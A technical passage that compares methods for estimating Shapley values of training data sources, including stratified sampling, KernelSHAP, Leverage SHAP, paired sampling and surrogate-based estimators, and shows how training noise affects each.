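Rozemberczki and colleagues trace stratified Shapley estimates to Maleki and colleagues (2013), followed by Castro and colleagues (2017) and Burgess and Chapman (2021). In *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) adapted the idea to training data and replaced the pilot with a formula. The standard deviation of the contributions cannot exceed half their range, and under uniform stability, the range for a loss is at most proportional to 1/(k + 1). Wu, Jia and colleagues therefore suggest making tₖ proportional to 1/(k + 1), or to a power of k + 1 between −1 and −1/2.

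With 100 players, the 1/(k + 1) rule puts half of the samples into coalitions of at most six players. It gives 19% to the empty coalition, even though that stratum contains only one coalition and, without training noise, needs only one run.

Their guarantee needs this many contributions per player for an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$T\ge\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}(\log n+1)^2$$

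For contributions between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives the same bound for permutation sampling but without the last factor, which is about 31 for 100 players. Neither bound depends on the variance, which stratification reduces.

Sampling each subset size separately greatly reduced the measured variance when Wu and colleagues valued 100 training examples for logistic regression on nine datasets, with 150 contributions per example. In units of 10⁻⁶, the variance was 55 to 79 for permutation sampling, 2.3 to 4.9 for an equal split between sizes, and 1.7 to 2.6 for the 1/(k + 1) rule. Nearly all of the reduction came from separating the sizes rather than from the 1/(k + 1) rule. The comparison somewhat favours stratification, because 150 contributions per example take up to 30,000 training runs with stratification and 15,000 with permutation sampling.

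Part of the gain may also come from Wu and colleagues' convention that the empty coalition has zero utility, which credits the first example in each order with a model's entire accuracy. If a model trained on one example scores 0.60, that jump alone adds about 24 × 10⁻⁶ to the variance after 150 orders. Stratification removes this added variance, but so would training each one-example model once and computing that stratum exactly.

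### What training noise changes

Both scores in a marginal contribution include training noise. With independent seeds, their variances add, so a contribution at size k has variance

$$\tau_k^2+2\sigma_k^2$$

where σₖ² is the noise variance for models of about that size. Neyman allocation must then make tₖ proportional to the square root of this total. The table shows what happens to the standard error in the three-stratum example when every run has noise with a standard deviation of 0.03.

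| Division of 100 contributions (small, medium, large) | No noise | Noise of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Left to chance | 0.0064 | 0.0077 |
| Equal | 0.0039 | 0.0058 |
| 60, 30, 10 (best without noise) | 0.0033 | 0.0064 |
| 43, 31, 26 (best with noise) | 0.0036 | 0.0056 |

With noise, the allocation that was best without it is worse than an equal split. It samples only ten contributions from large coalitions because the player's real effect barely varies there. The noise is as strong there as anywhere else, so that stratum now accounts for half of the variance.

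The 1/(k + 1) rule has the same problem on a larger scale. With 100 players and equal noise at all sizes, the noise adds 2.6 times as much variance under this rule as under an equal split. If τₖ is 0.10/(k + 1), which is 0.05 for coalitions of one player, the rule has higher variance than an equal split once the noise exceeds about 0.0036, roughly a third of a percentage point of accuracy. When the noise is 0.013, the rule's variance is 2.3 times that of the equal split. The models that Wu and colleagues tested, such as logistic regression and nearest neighbours, involve little or no randomness in training, so this problem could not have shown up in their experiments.

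Wei, Tong and colleagues (2025) skip large coalitions altogether in *Efficient Data Valuation Approximation in Federated Learning*. Their players are organisations that train a shared model without pooling their data. With ten players and a budget of 32 coalitions, the method evaluates the empty coalition and every single player, then spends the rest on pairs. On a handwriting dataset, its relative ℓ2 error was 0.02, compared with about 0.8 for truncated permutation sampling. The method works when accuracy levels off after one or two players, but like δ-Shapley's low band, it may miss behaviours that need more data.

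Noise can also vary with coalition size. If it is strongest in models trained on very little data, small coalitions should get more runs. If the utility is 1 for a dangerous model and 0 otherwise, the noise variance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that training produces a dangerous model. If p is 0.02 for the full dataset and zero for small coalitions, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.14 at full size and none at small sizes. Most of the budget should then go to large coalitions, the reverse of the 1/(k + 1) rule.

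A pilot that retrains with a fresh seed each time needs no separate noise estimate in any of these cases, because the spread of its observed contributions already includes the noise. A separate estimate is needed if the pilot uses a deterministic stand-in, such as a nearest-neighbour model, because the spread then leaves out the retraining noise.

Allocating samples by a poor proxy can give worse estimates than allocating them equally. In Jia and Pei's *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026), players supply a new random sample of their data each time, so utilities vary between repetitions much as they do between seeds. One method draws larger samples from players whose data are more dispersed, while keeping the total sample size fixed. On a wine-quality dataset, its estimates of the expected Shapley values had 2% to 136% higher variance than those from equal samples across the four settings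 compared. With only five repetitions, the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### Using every run for every player

Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues (2024), in *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions*, avoid the two-run cost by never pairing models at all. They write each stratum's mean contribution as a difference of two averages:

$$\phi_i=\frac1n\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\big(\phi_{i,k}^{+}-\phi_{i,k}^{-}\big)$$

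The plus term is the average utility of coalitions containing player i and k others, and the minus term is the average utility of coalitions of k players without i. The two averages can come from unrelated models. The basic method, SVARM, estimates both terms without separating coalitions by size. Stratified SVARM keeps a running average of each term for every player and size.

Suppose the method trains a model on a coalition of 30 out of 100 players. The score goes into the plus average of each of the 30 members, at k = 29, and into the minus average of each of the 70 others, at k = 30. A single run updates one average for every player. A player is rarely in a small coalition and rarely outside a large one, so the method draws small and large sizes more often than medium ones to give the averages similar numbers of scores.

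Before this sampling starts, the method trains every coalition of size 1, n − 1 and n, and collects at least one score for each remaining average. If m′ runs remain after this warm-up, the variance satisfies

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi_i)\le\frac{2\log n}{n\,m'}\sum_{k=1}^{n-3}\big(u_{i,k}^{+\,2}+u_{i,k+1}^{-\,2}\big)$$

where the u² terms are the variances of utility among the coalitions in each group. Training noise adds its own variance to each of them.

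With 100 players, the warm-up takes 1,141 runs, so a budget of 1,000 is too small to complete it. A budget of 2,000 leaves 859 runs after the warm-up. If the utilities of same-size coalitions have a standard deviation of 0.03, the bound gives a standard error of 0.0043. Permutation sampling gives 0.011 if contributions have a standard deviation of 0.05. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 raises these standard errors to 0.0061 and 0.015.

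Stratified SVARM loses this advantage when a few players dominate. Suppose one source adds 0.30 to the value of every coalition that contains it. That alone raises the bound for every other player to 0.018. The other players' marginal contributions don't change, because the two models compared for each contribution either both include the dominant source or both exclude it.

Noise also leaves an error that a larger budget does not remove, because Kolpaczki and colleagues treat the averages computed in full during the warm-up as exact and never sample those subset sizes again. With ten players and noise of 0.03, the standard error from these runs is about 0.005. Repeating them with new seeds solves the problem.

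Kolpaczki and colleagues tested the method on artificial games and on explanations of already trained models with 14 features, none of which required retraining. A variant that skips most of the warm-up and never draws the same coalition twice was comparable to KernelSHAP in accuracy.

### Fewer strata

Using a separate stratum for every player and subset size quickly creates too many strata. With 100 players there are 10,000, and estimating the standard deviation in each takes at least two contributions. Since each contribution takes up to two training runs, a pilot with two per stratum would need up to 40,000 runs before the main stage began.

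Kolpaczki and colleagues suggest merging several sizes into one stratum. Merging sacrifices little if these wider strata, or bands, are narrow where contributions change fastest. With 100 players and mean contributions that fall with subset size k as 1/(k + 1), five bands (size 0, sizes 1–3, 4–12, 13–35 and 36–99) still remove 96% of the variance between sizes. Using five bands also shrinks the pilot to at most 2,000 runs. Because the bands differ in width, the allocation must multiply each band's standard deviation by its share of the sizes.

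Strata can also be based on relationships between players. In the three-source example, all of A's remaining variance comes from whether B is present, so splitting coalitions by B's presence would remove it. *Relation-Stratified Sampling for Shapley Values Estimation in Relational Databases* (2025) applies this idea to databases, stratifying by the relations in the data and adjusting the allocation during sampling. For training data, near-duplication would be a natural relationship to stratify by.

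*TS-Neyman* (2026), a general method for stratified estimation, changes the pilot by using posterior sampling. Posterior sampling repeatedly draws plausible values for the unknown quantities, given the results so far, and uses them to choose what to do next. A stratum with few results therefore still has some chance of more runs, even if its early samples happened to agree.

*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to meeting the needs of retraining. Its method, EASE, uses the same allocation over coalition sizes for all players, so they can share a single pilot. The pilot uses 20% of the budget, and its runs are reused in the final estimate. Shares from 10% to 40% performed similarly. EASE also fits a surrogate to the utilities and allocates the remaining runs according to the variation the surrogate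 doesn't explain. If one source adds 0.30 wherever it appears, the surrogate can account for that effect, which removes the main weakness of Stratified SVARM.

Liu and colleagues tested EASE partly on retrained models. The players were the 50 US states, each supplying 500 census records, and the models predicted which Pennsylvania residents earn more than $50,000. With either logistic regression or boosted decision trees, EASE had the lowest error over most of the range up to 10,000 runs. Their theory assumes exact utilities. If the utilities were noisy, the unexplained variation would include the training noise, so the unmodified method would shift more of its samples to the noisier subset sizes.

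## How does KernelSHAP learn about every value from each trained model?

KernelSHAP, like Stratified SVARM, uses every score to estimate every player's value. It copes better than Stratified SVARM with a single dominant source because it estimates all the values together, in a regression that treats a coalition's gain as roughly the sum of its members' contributions. Lundberg and Lee published it in 2017 to explain the predictions of finished models, where each evaluation takes a fraction of a second, but it works with any utility, including the score of a retrained model.

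### The least-squares theorem

Suppose we approximate the gain v(S) − v(∅) by adding up fixed numbers xᵢ, one for each member of S. Unless utility really is additive, no choice of numbers fits every coalition. Charnes and colleagues proved in 1988 that the best compromise, under one particular weighting, is the list of Shapley values:

$$\phi=\arg\min_{x}\sum_{0<|S|<n} w(|S|)\Big[v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}x_i\Big]^2,\qquad w(s)=\frac{1}{s(n-s)\binom{n}{s}}$$

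The numbers must also add up to v(N) − v(∅). The sum covers every coalition except the full and empty ones, which enter only through v(∅) and this constraint.

With three sources, w(1) and w(2) are both 1/6, so the six coalitions count equally. Write a, b and c for the three numbers, which must add up to 0.30. Source A alone gains 0.20, so its squared error is (a − 0.20)². B and C together gain 0.19, and the constraint makes their predicted gain 0.30 − a, so their squared error is (a − 0.11)². Treating the other coalitions the same way gives the total

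$$(a-0.20)^2+(a-0.11)^2+(b-0.16)^2+(b-0.08)^2+2(c-0.02)^2$$

Without the constraint, the minimum would be at 0.155, 0.120 and 0.020, which add up to 0.295. The constraint adds the missing 0.005 in equal parts, giving 0.157, 0.122 and 0.022, the same values as those from the six orders of arrival.

Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, give a short proof. Solving the constrained problem yields

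$$\phi_i=\frac{v(N)-v(\emptyset)}{n}+\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{v(S)}{s\binom{n}{s}}-\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{v(S)}{(n-s)\binom{n}{s}}$$

where s is the size of S and both sums leave out the full and empty coalitions. These are the weights in the definition of the Shapley value, with the two halves of each marginal contribution written separately.

The formula also shows why each run contributes to every player's estimate. As in Stratified SVARM, each score counts positively for the coalition's members and negatively for everyone else. Here the positive and negative contributions sum to zero, so a high score raises the members' estimates and lowers the other players' by the same total amount.

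### The algorithm

The theorem needs all 2ⁿ utilities. KernelSHAP solves the same problem on a sample:

1. Train on the full dataset to get v(N), and measure v(∅) or set it by convention.
2. Draw a size s between 1 and n − 1 with probability proportional to 1/[s(n − s)], pick s players at random, and train one model on their data.
3. Repeat step 2 until the training budget runs out.
4. Find the n numbers that add up to v(N) − v(∅) and have the smallest sum of squared errors over the sampled coalitions.

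The regression in step 4 needs no weights, because step 2 already draws each coalition with probability proportional to w. (Group testing draws coalition sizes with the same probabilities.) Solving the regression takes on the order of mn² operations, about ten million for 1,000 runs and 100 players, which is negligible next to training.

### The unbiased version

The regression's solution depends on how often each pair of players appears together in the sampled coalitions. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, point out that the expected frequencies can be computed from the sampling probabilities without training any models. Replacing the observed frequencies with the expected ones makes the estimate a simple average of terms that are each linear in a score. This version is unbiased, and its variance has an explicit formula and falls as 1/m.

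The unbiased version is also much less accurate. Covert and Lee compared the two versions on four tabular datasets, hiding features from finished models. To reach the same mean squared error, the unbiased version needed between 24 and about 1,270 times as many samples as the standard one. The standard version's bias was negligible in their tests.

An additive utility shows where the difference comes from. Suppose 100 sources each add exactly 0.003 to the accuracy of any coalition, starting from 0.50, with no training noise. The standard version finds the exact value of every source once the sampled coalitions determine a unique fit, which takes at least 99 coalitions. The unbiased version multiplies raw scores by large positive and negative factors, as group testing does, and relies on averaging to cancel the resulting large terms. After 1,000 runs, its standard error is still about 0.066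 per source, 22 times the value it is estimating.

The regression therefore makes errors only where utility departs from additivity, and a dominant source that adds the same amount everywhere does no harm.

*Shapley Values* pointed out that the open question of whether the standard version is biased has no proper answer, because there is always some chance that the sampled coalitions don't determine a unique fit. The paper also proves that as the sample grows, the errors become normally distributed and shrink as 1/√m. In an example with four players, the resulting formula for the standard error was already accurate at 256 samples.

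### Leverage scores

Drawing coalitions in proportion to their weight in the theorem is a heuristic. Statisticians measure how much an observation matters to a regression by its *leverage score*. If the observations form the rows of a matrix X, the score of row x is

$$\ell=x\,(X^{\top}X)^{+}x^{\top}$$

where the plus sign denotes a pseudoinverse. The score lies between 0 and 1. A row with a score of 1 provides the only information about some combination of the coefficients, while a row with a score near 0 mostly repeats what other rows provide.

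Musco and Witter calculate these scores for the Shapley regression. Since the constraint fixes the sum of the values, only the differences from an equal split remain to be estimated. The row for a coalition of size s then has the entry √w(s)·(1 − s/n) for each member and −√w(s)·s/n for everyone else, and its squared length is w(s)·s(n − s)/n. For this particular matrix, the leverage score is just n times the squared length:

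$$\ell(S)=w(s)\,s(n-s)=\binom{n}{s}^{-1}$$

Very small and very large coalitions have high weights but short rows, and the two effects cancel. The coalitions of any one size have a total leverage of exactly 1, so sampling by leverage draws every size equally often. Musco and Witter's method, *Leverage SHAP*, builds on this result by sampling this way and then weighting each squared error by 1/[s(n − s)] to restore the theorem's weighting.

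A compromise draws sizes in proportion to 1/√(s(n − s)). Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, prove that this is the best choice for the unbiased version if one knows only an upper limit on the size of the utilities. With 100 players, the three rules divide 1,000 runs very differently:

| Size drawn in proportion to | Runs on a single player | Runs on exactly 50 players |
|---|---|---|
| 1/[s(n − s)] (KernelSHAP) | 98 | 4 |
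| 1/√(s(n − s)) | 35 | 7 |
| Equal (Leverage SHAP) | 10 | 10 |

KernelSHAP's 98 single-player draws would include many repeats, covering only about 63 of the 100 players. Practical implementations therefore sample without replacement.

### What the guarantees promise

For Leverage SHAP, Musco and Witter prove that an expected number of runs of order

$$n\log\frac{n}{\delta}+\frac{n}{\varepsilon\delta}$$

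is enough for the weighted sum of squared errors over all coalitions to be at most 1 + ε times its minimum, with probability at least 1 − δ. In this formula ε is a relative excess in the quality of the fit, not a distance between estimated and true values. To get a distance, they define

$$\gamma=\frac{\text{weighted squared error of the best additive fit}}{\text{weighted squared variation that the fit explains}}$$

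where the variation is measured from an equal split of the total gain. The estimates then satisfy

$$\lVert\hat\phi-\phi\rVert_2^2\le\varepsilon\gamma\lVert\phi\rVert_2^2$$

If utility is additive, γ is zero, and in the three-source example it is 0.37. Musco and Witter computed γ for predictions on four small datasets with 4 to 12 features and found medians between 0.14 and 0.40. When they constructed artificial utilities with larger γ, the errors of all the regression methods grew.

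With 100 players, γ = 0.4 and δ = 0.05, keeping the ℓ2 error within 10% of the length of φ requires ε = 0.025. The second term alone is then 80,000 runs, before multiplying by the theorem's unspecified constant. Typical errors are much smaller than this bound suggests. For sampling with equal sizes, the expected squared error relative to the squared length of φ is at most about nγ/m, by a first-order calculation. With γ = 0.4 and ten runs per player, this is 0.04, which corresponds to an ℓ2 error of about 20% of the length of φ. On the Adult census data, where the median γ was 0.40, Leverage SHAP without paired sampling had an average relative squared error of 0.0425.

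KernelSHAP itself had no guarantee for finite samples until Chen, Seshadri and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values*, proved one. For an ℓ2 error below ε, where ε is now an ordinary distance, the number of runs grows as

$$\frac{B}{\delta\varepsilon^2}+n\log n\,\log\frac{n}{\delta}$$

where B is a weighted sum of the squared errors of the best additive fit. The unbiased version has a similar bound, but its B depends on the gains themselves instead of the errors of the fit, which explains its poor accuracy. In the worst case, KernelSHAP's B is larger than that of Leverage SHAP by a factor of order log n. It can also be smaller by a factor of up to n/log n if the fit is poor mainly for very small and very large coalitions. On decision-tree models, Chen and colleagues found that all three rules for drawing sizes performed comparably,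 with equal sizes slightly ahead.

Neither γ nor B is available to a user, since computing them takes all 2ⁿ utilities. A bound from Li and colleagues for the unbiased version avoids this difficulty by using only C, the largest absolute utility. An ℓ2 error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ takes

$$m=\frac{4nC^2}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\sum_{s=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{\sqrt{s(n-s)}}\Big)^2\log\frac{2}{\delta}$$

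runs. The proof treats the list of errors as a single vector instead of bounding each player's error separately, and this removes a factor of log n from earlier bounds. In the case used before, with 100 players, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and accuracies between 0 and 1, we can subtract 0.5 from every score to make C equal to 0.5. The formula then gives about 300,000 runs, compared with 3.2 million for the improved group testing and 16.6 million for permutation sampling. At an hour per run, that is still 34 years.

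All of these guarantees apply to the whole list of values and only loosely limit the error for any one player. Suppose one source has a value of 0.30 and 99 others have values near 0.003. The length of φ is then about 0.30, and a 5% error is 0.015. Spread evenly, this error would put each estimate off by 0.0015, half the value of a typical source. The guarantee also allows the entire error to fall on one small source, whose estimate could then have the wrong sign.

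Musco and Witter show that approximating each player's value to within any constant factor is NP-hard in general. This is because utility may be zero for every coalition except one. The players' values are then not zero, but no method can tell this game from one in which every utility is zero until it happens to train on the exceptional coalition. A harmful behaviour that appears only for a rare combination of sources is close to this case.

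### Training on complements

Paired sampling trains on each sampled coalition S and also on its complement, the players left out of S. The coefficients in the formula for φᵢ explain why this is useful. If S contains player i, the coefficient of v(S) is 1/[s·C(n, s)], and that of the complement is exactly the opposite. We can therefore group the terms in pairs:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{v(S)-v(N\setminus S)}{s\binom{n}{s}}$$

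where the sum now includes the full coalition. For source A, the four terms are 0.003, 0.043, 0.010 and 0.100, which again give 0.157.

Any utility is the sum of an odd part, [v(S) − v(N∖S)]/2, and an even part, [v(S) + v(N∖S)]/2. The formula contains only the odd part, so the even part has no effect on the Shapley values. In ordinary regression on a random sample, however, the even part acts as extra error. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, prove that when every sampled coalition comes with its complement, the regression splits into two separate problems, one for each part. The fit to the even part then cannot disturb the estimated values. (They use this result to design a new estimator, OddSHAP, which fits only odd terms.)

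An interaction between two players, such as the overlap between A and B, affects the additive fit only through the even part, so paired sampling handles all two-player interactions without error. *Shapley Values* had already proved this special case, showing that n − 1 suitably chosen coalitions and their complements give the exact values if utility contains no interactions among three or more players. For 100 players, that is 198 runs plus one on the full dataset.

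The three-way interaction in the three-source example is small, at −0.01. If we train on A, on B with C, on C, and on A with B, the regression estimates the values of A, B and C as 0.155, 0.125 and 0.020, each within 0.0034 of the exact Shapley value. If we instead use the four runs to train on A, on B, on C, and on A with B, only C is paired with its complement. The estimates are then 0.168, 0.128 and 0.004, which makes C look almost worthless.

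Musco and Witter measured the effect of pairing on tree-based models, whose exact Shapley values are easy to compute. The table gives the mean squared error relative to the squared length of φ, with ten evaluations per feature.

| Method | Adult (12 features) | NHANES (79) | Communities (101) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, unpaired | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.118 |
| Leverage SHAP, unpaired | 0.043 | 0.033 | 0.067 |
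| KernelSHAP, paired | 0.0064 | 0.0077 | 0.026 |
| Permutation sampling (SHAP library) | 0.013 | 0.0057 | 0.029 |
| Leverage SHAP, paired | 0.0042 | 0.0051 | 0.014 |

Pairing matters more than the choice of sizes. The widely used SHAP library's version of KernelSHAP already uses pairing and sampling without replacement, and Leverage SHAP averaged about half its error across the datasets and budgets tested. In a separate comparison on NHANES health data with 5,864 evaluations, Fumagalli and colleagues found mean squared errors of 0.047 for unbiased KernelSHAP, 0.040 for SVARM, 0.0035 for permutation sampling and 0.0006 for Leverage SHAP. All of these experiments hid features from finished models and used exact utilities, so they show only how the methods handle sampling error.

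Like reversing orders, pairing can waste runs if the number of players is odd and a behaviour appears only when more than half of them have joined. If we score the behaviour 1 when present and −1 when absent, the complement's score is always the opposite of the coalition's, and pairing doubles the variance of the unbiased version for the same number of runs. This game is a counterexample to Covert and Lee's conclusion that pairing lowers the variance of every player's estimate in any game. Li and colleagues show that pairing reduces the total expected squared error of the unbiased version whenever the average product of the two scores in a pair is positive, as it is for accuracy.

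*Shapley Values* proves that, for the standard version, pairing never increases the variance in large samples. However, the proof compares n pairs with n single coalitions, so the paired version gets twice as many runs. Fumagalli and colleagues say that no general guarantee exists, although pairing did better on every dataset they tested.

### When every utility is a training run

The regression fits most scores only approximately, but it treats v(N) and v(∅) as exact and constrains the estimates to sum to v(N) − v(∅). When v(N) comes from a single training run, noise in that score makes the estimates add up to the wrong total.

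If we had trained on every coalition, an error in v(N) would have little effect. The formula for φᵢ contains v(N) only in its first term, so an error of e changes every value by e/n. With 100 players and an error of 0.013, each value changes by 0.00013. The ranking of the players stays the same, and only values very close to zero can change sign.

In a sample, an error in v(N) spreads unevenly across players. If v(N) is too high by 0.01 in the five-run estimate above, which is based on A, C and their complements, the estimates for A and C each rise by 0.005, while B's does not change. The size of this effect can be approximated with a first-order calculation for 100 players and 1,000 paired runs with equal sizes, assuming that every run has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.013. The noise in the 1,000 sampled runs contributes about 0.0013 to each player's standard error. The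 noise in the single full-data run contributes about 0.0007, which is nearly a quarter of the total noise variance. Averaging ten full-data runs reduces that share to about 3% and requires nine extra runs.

Reusing samples reduces the error from this noise. With 1,000 runs, permutation sampling estimates each player's value from ten contributions, so the noise produces a standard error of about 0.0058. KernelSHAP averages the noise over all 1,000 runs for every player.

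Covert and Lee study a similar setting, in which the utility varies at random. They prove that the estimates converge to the values for expected utility even with one random evaluation per sampled coalition. However, their method first computes the expected v(N) and v(∅), which for retraining means averaging over several seeds. The bound from Li and colleagues also applies to noisy scores under the same condition, since its proof requires only that the terms be independent and bounded. Each run must therefore use a fresh seed, and C must cover the observed scores.

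An unrealistic convention for v(∅) distorts the estimates more than noise does. In the three-source example, setting v(∅) to 0 instead of 0.50 raises every true value equally, but it also makes utility far from additive, and γ rises from 0.37 to about 26. The five-run estimate for B is then 0.125, while its true value is 0.288. Running the regression with v(∅) at chance level and adding the equal increase to each estimate afterwards avoids this problem.

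## Can a learned model replace some of the training runs?

KernelSHAP fits an additive function to the scores of some coalitions and uses it in place of the utilities of all the others. A more flexible function could also capture overlaps and other interactions between players, and so predict the missing utilities better. Any function used this way is a *surrogate*. It predicts a coalition's utility, and it has to be simple enough that its Shapley values are easy to compute.

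An *amortized estimator* predicts Shapley values instead of utilities. Its input is a description of a player, such as a training image and its label. It learns from rough estimates of many players' values, so runs for similar players partly make up for having too few runs for any one player.

A surrogate is easier to check than an amortized estimator, because each new training run produces a score to compare with the surrogate's prediction. Checking an amortized estimator's prediction for one player requires computing an accurate estimate of that player's Shapley value, which the method was meant to avoid.

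### Correcting a surrogate's errors

Shapley values are linear in the utility, so for any surrogate f

$$\phi(v)=\phi(f)+\phi(v-f)$$

The first term requires no training runs beyond those used to fit f. The second requires additional runs, but if f fits well, the residuals v − f are small, and so is the sampling error in estimating their Shapley values.

In the three-source example, suppose a surrogate predicts 0.53, plus 0.15 if A is present, 0.12 if B is present and 0.02 if C is present. Its Shapley values are 0.15, 0.12 and 0.02. The residuals for the eight coalitions lie between −0.03 and 0.02, and their Shapley values are 0.0067, 0.0017 and 0.0017. Adding these to the surrogate's values gives the exact Shapley values of 0.157, 0.122 and 0.022.

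Suppose we know v(∅) and v(N), and each run trains a model on one of the other six coalitions, chosen with equal probability. An estimate of A's Shapley value from one suitably weighted raw score has a standard deviation of 0.97. Subtracting 0.65 from every score first lowers that to 0.077, and subtracting the surrogate's predictions instead lowers it to 0.029. Using the surrogate thus takes about a seventh as many runs as using the constant to reach the same precision.

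Regression MSR, the method introduced in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, turns the identity into an algorithm. (MSR stands for maximum sample reuse, since every score counts towards every player's estimate.)

1. Draw m random coalitions, train a model on each, and divide the results into k groups. The paper uses ten.
2. Set one group aside and fit a surrogate f to the scores in the other groups.
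3. Compute the surrogate's Shapley values.
4. Estimate φ(v − f) from the residuals in the group set aside, and add the result to the surrogate's values.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with each group set aside in turn, and average the k lists of estimates.

If H is the group set aside and q(S) is the probability of drawing coalition S, the estimate for player i in step 4 is

$$\hat\phi_i=\phi_i(f)+\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{S\in H}\frac{a_i(S)}{q(S)}\big[v(S)-f(S)\big]$$

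where aᵢ(S) is the coefficient of v(S) in the formula for φᵢ behind KernelSHAP, positive if player i belongs to S and negative otherwise. Dividing by q(S) offsets the chance of drawing S, so the expected value of each term is the sum of aᵢ(S)[v(S) − f(S)] over all coalitions. That sum is exactly φᵢ(v − f), which makes the estimate unbiased however badly f fits.

### Why the correction needs separate runs

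The argument for unbiasedness requires f to be fixed before we draw the coalitions in H. Using separate groups for fitting and correcting is called *cross-fitting*. Without it, the correction can miss a flexible surrogate's errors. Suppose a surrogate built from decision trees reproduces every observed score exactly. If we compute the correction from those same scores, every residual is zero and so is the correction, even if the surrogate's predictions for all other coalitions are wrong.

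In the paper's tests, correcting tree surrogates with the same runs used to fit them typically gave 1.8 times the error of cross-fitting. For additive surrogates, the two approaches were about equally accurate. With an additive surrogate and Shapley weights, the correction from the fitting runs is always zero, and the method becomes Leverage SHAP.

Cross-fitting also keeps training noise from biasing the estimate. If every run has a fresh seed, the noise in a held-out score has mean zero whatever f predicts, so the estimate is still unbiased for expected utility. But a surrogate can't reduce that noise, because v(S) − f(S) contains all of it. In the three-source example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 raises the standard deviation of a single-run estimate for A from 0.029 to about 0.051.

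Trees suit this method because their Shapley values are easy to compute. A tree surrogate splits on whether a player, such as source 7, is in the coalition, so each leaf requires certain players to be present and others absent. If a leaf requires s players to be present and t to be absent, a required player who arrives in random order completes the leaf's conditions with probability (s − 1)!t!/(s + t)!, and its value from the leaf is that probability times the leaf's prediction. A player who must be absent gets −s!(t − 1)!/(s + t)! times the prediction. For example, if a leaf requires A to be present and B absent, A gets half of the leaf's prediction and B gets minus half. Adding up the leaves gives the Shapley values of the whole tree.

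The paper proves a bound on the squared ℓ2 error that is proportional to the surrogate's weighted squared error and falls as 1/m. Halving the surrogate's residuals therefore cuts the number of runs needed for the same bound to a quarter, if training noise is negligible. A poor surrogate leaves large residuals, which make the estimate imprecise, though still unbiased.

On eight feature-attribution datasets, with 40 evaluations per player, Regression MSR with trees had an average relative squared error of 0.00014, compared with 0.00046 for Leverage SHAP, 0.00088 for KernelSHAP and 0.0015 for permutation sampling. The trees' advantage grew with more evaluations, but with few evaluations per player they did worse than KernelSHAP. With 100 data sources as players, 40 evaluations per player would require 4,000 training runs.

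These scores were predictions from already trained models with some features hidden, so they contained no training noise. In a separate test, the paper added normally distributed noise to the scores. The tree version was still the most accurate method, and its lead was largest when the noise was small.

### One error formula for several estimators

Methods that seem unrelated turn out to differ mainly in their choice of surrogate. Liu and colleagues prove that weighted averages, KernelSHAP and regression-adjusted estimators share the same leading error term:

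$$\mathbb E\,\lVert\hat\phi-\phi\rVert_2^2\approx\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^n\operatorname{Var}_{S\sim q}\!\left[\frac{a_i(S)}{q(S)}\big(v(S)-h_i(S)\big)\right]$$

Here q is again the probability of drawing each coalition, and hᵢ is a surrogate that the method uses for player i, either explicitly or implicitly in its arithmetic.

| Method | Surrogate in the error formula |
|---|---|
| Unbiased KernelSHAP | Zero for every coalition |
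| Stratified SVARM | The average score of coalitions of the same size that also contain, or also lack, player i |
| KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP | The best additive fit |
| Regression MSR | The fitted additive or tree model |

The choice of surrogate explains why unbiased KernelSHAP, which subtracts nothing from the raw scores, is inaccurate. It also explains why a dominant source causes problems for Stratified SVARM but not for an additive fit, because SVARM's averages for the other sources don't account for whether the dominant one is present.

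The formula leaves out a remainder that shrinks faster than 1/m. Liu and colleagues show that a budget of order n(log n)² makes this remainder relatively small for Leverage SHAP, while the corresponding budget for KernelSHAP is of order n(log n)⁴. For 100 players, the Leverage SHAP bound suggests about 2,100 runs before counting the unknown constant. With only a few runs per player, the formula may predict the actual error poorly.

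EASE, the estimator that Liu and colleagues tested on data from the 50 US states, chooses both q and the surrogate to make the leading term small. During its pilot stage, it alternates between updating the probabilities and refitting the surrogate, holding the other fixed each time. The first step gives more probability to the coalition sizes where the weighted residuals are largest, and the second minimises the variance in the formula. Regression MSR instead fixes its sampling probabilities in advance and fits its surrogate by ordinary squared error, so it may predict well on coalitions that matter little to the Shapley values.

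To isolate the effect of these choices, Liu and colleagues gave EASE the same family of surrogates as each competing method and compared the methods on artificial games with 40 players. EASE had lower error than Regression MSR at every budget when interactions among three or more players were strong. The gap narrowed as the effects of single players and pairs came to dominate, since an additive surrogate then left less error for the sampling probabilities to reduce.

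Their results also show that a surrogate can be too flexible. One version of EASE lets each player's effect vary with coalition size, which for 100 players means about 10,000 coefficients. With 40 players, it usually did better than the simple additive version, but it did worse as the number of players grew and the budget per player shrank. The census experiment needed a reference calculation of 200,000 evaluations for 50 players to measure errors. That is feasible for logistic regression on at most 25,000 records, but not for a large neural network.

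### OddSHAP

The number of possible interactions grows so quickly that a surrogate must leave most out. With 100 players there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. OddSHAP, from Fumagalli and colleagues, uses trees to choose which interactions to include.

It trains on pairs of complementary coalitions and describes utility with terms that equal 1 or −1, depending on whether an even or odd number of players from some group T are present. The terms for groups of odd size make up the odd part of utility, which alone determines the Shapley values, so OddSHAP looks only for those:

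1. Fit a tree model to the scores.
2. Find the largest odd-sized interactions in that model.
3. Run a regression on the single-player terms and these interactions, with about one term for every ten evaluations.
4. Compute the Shapley values of the fitted function.

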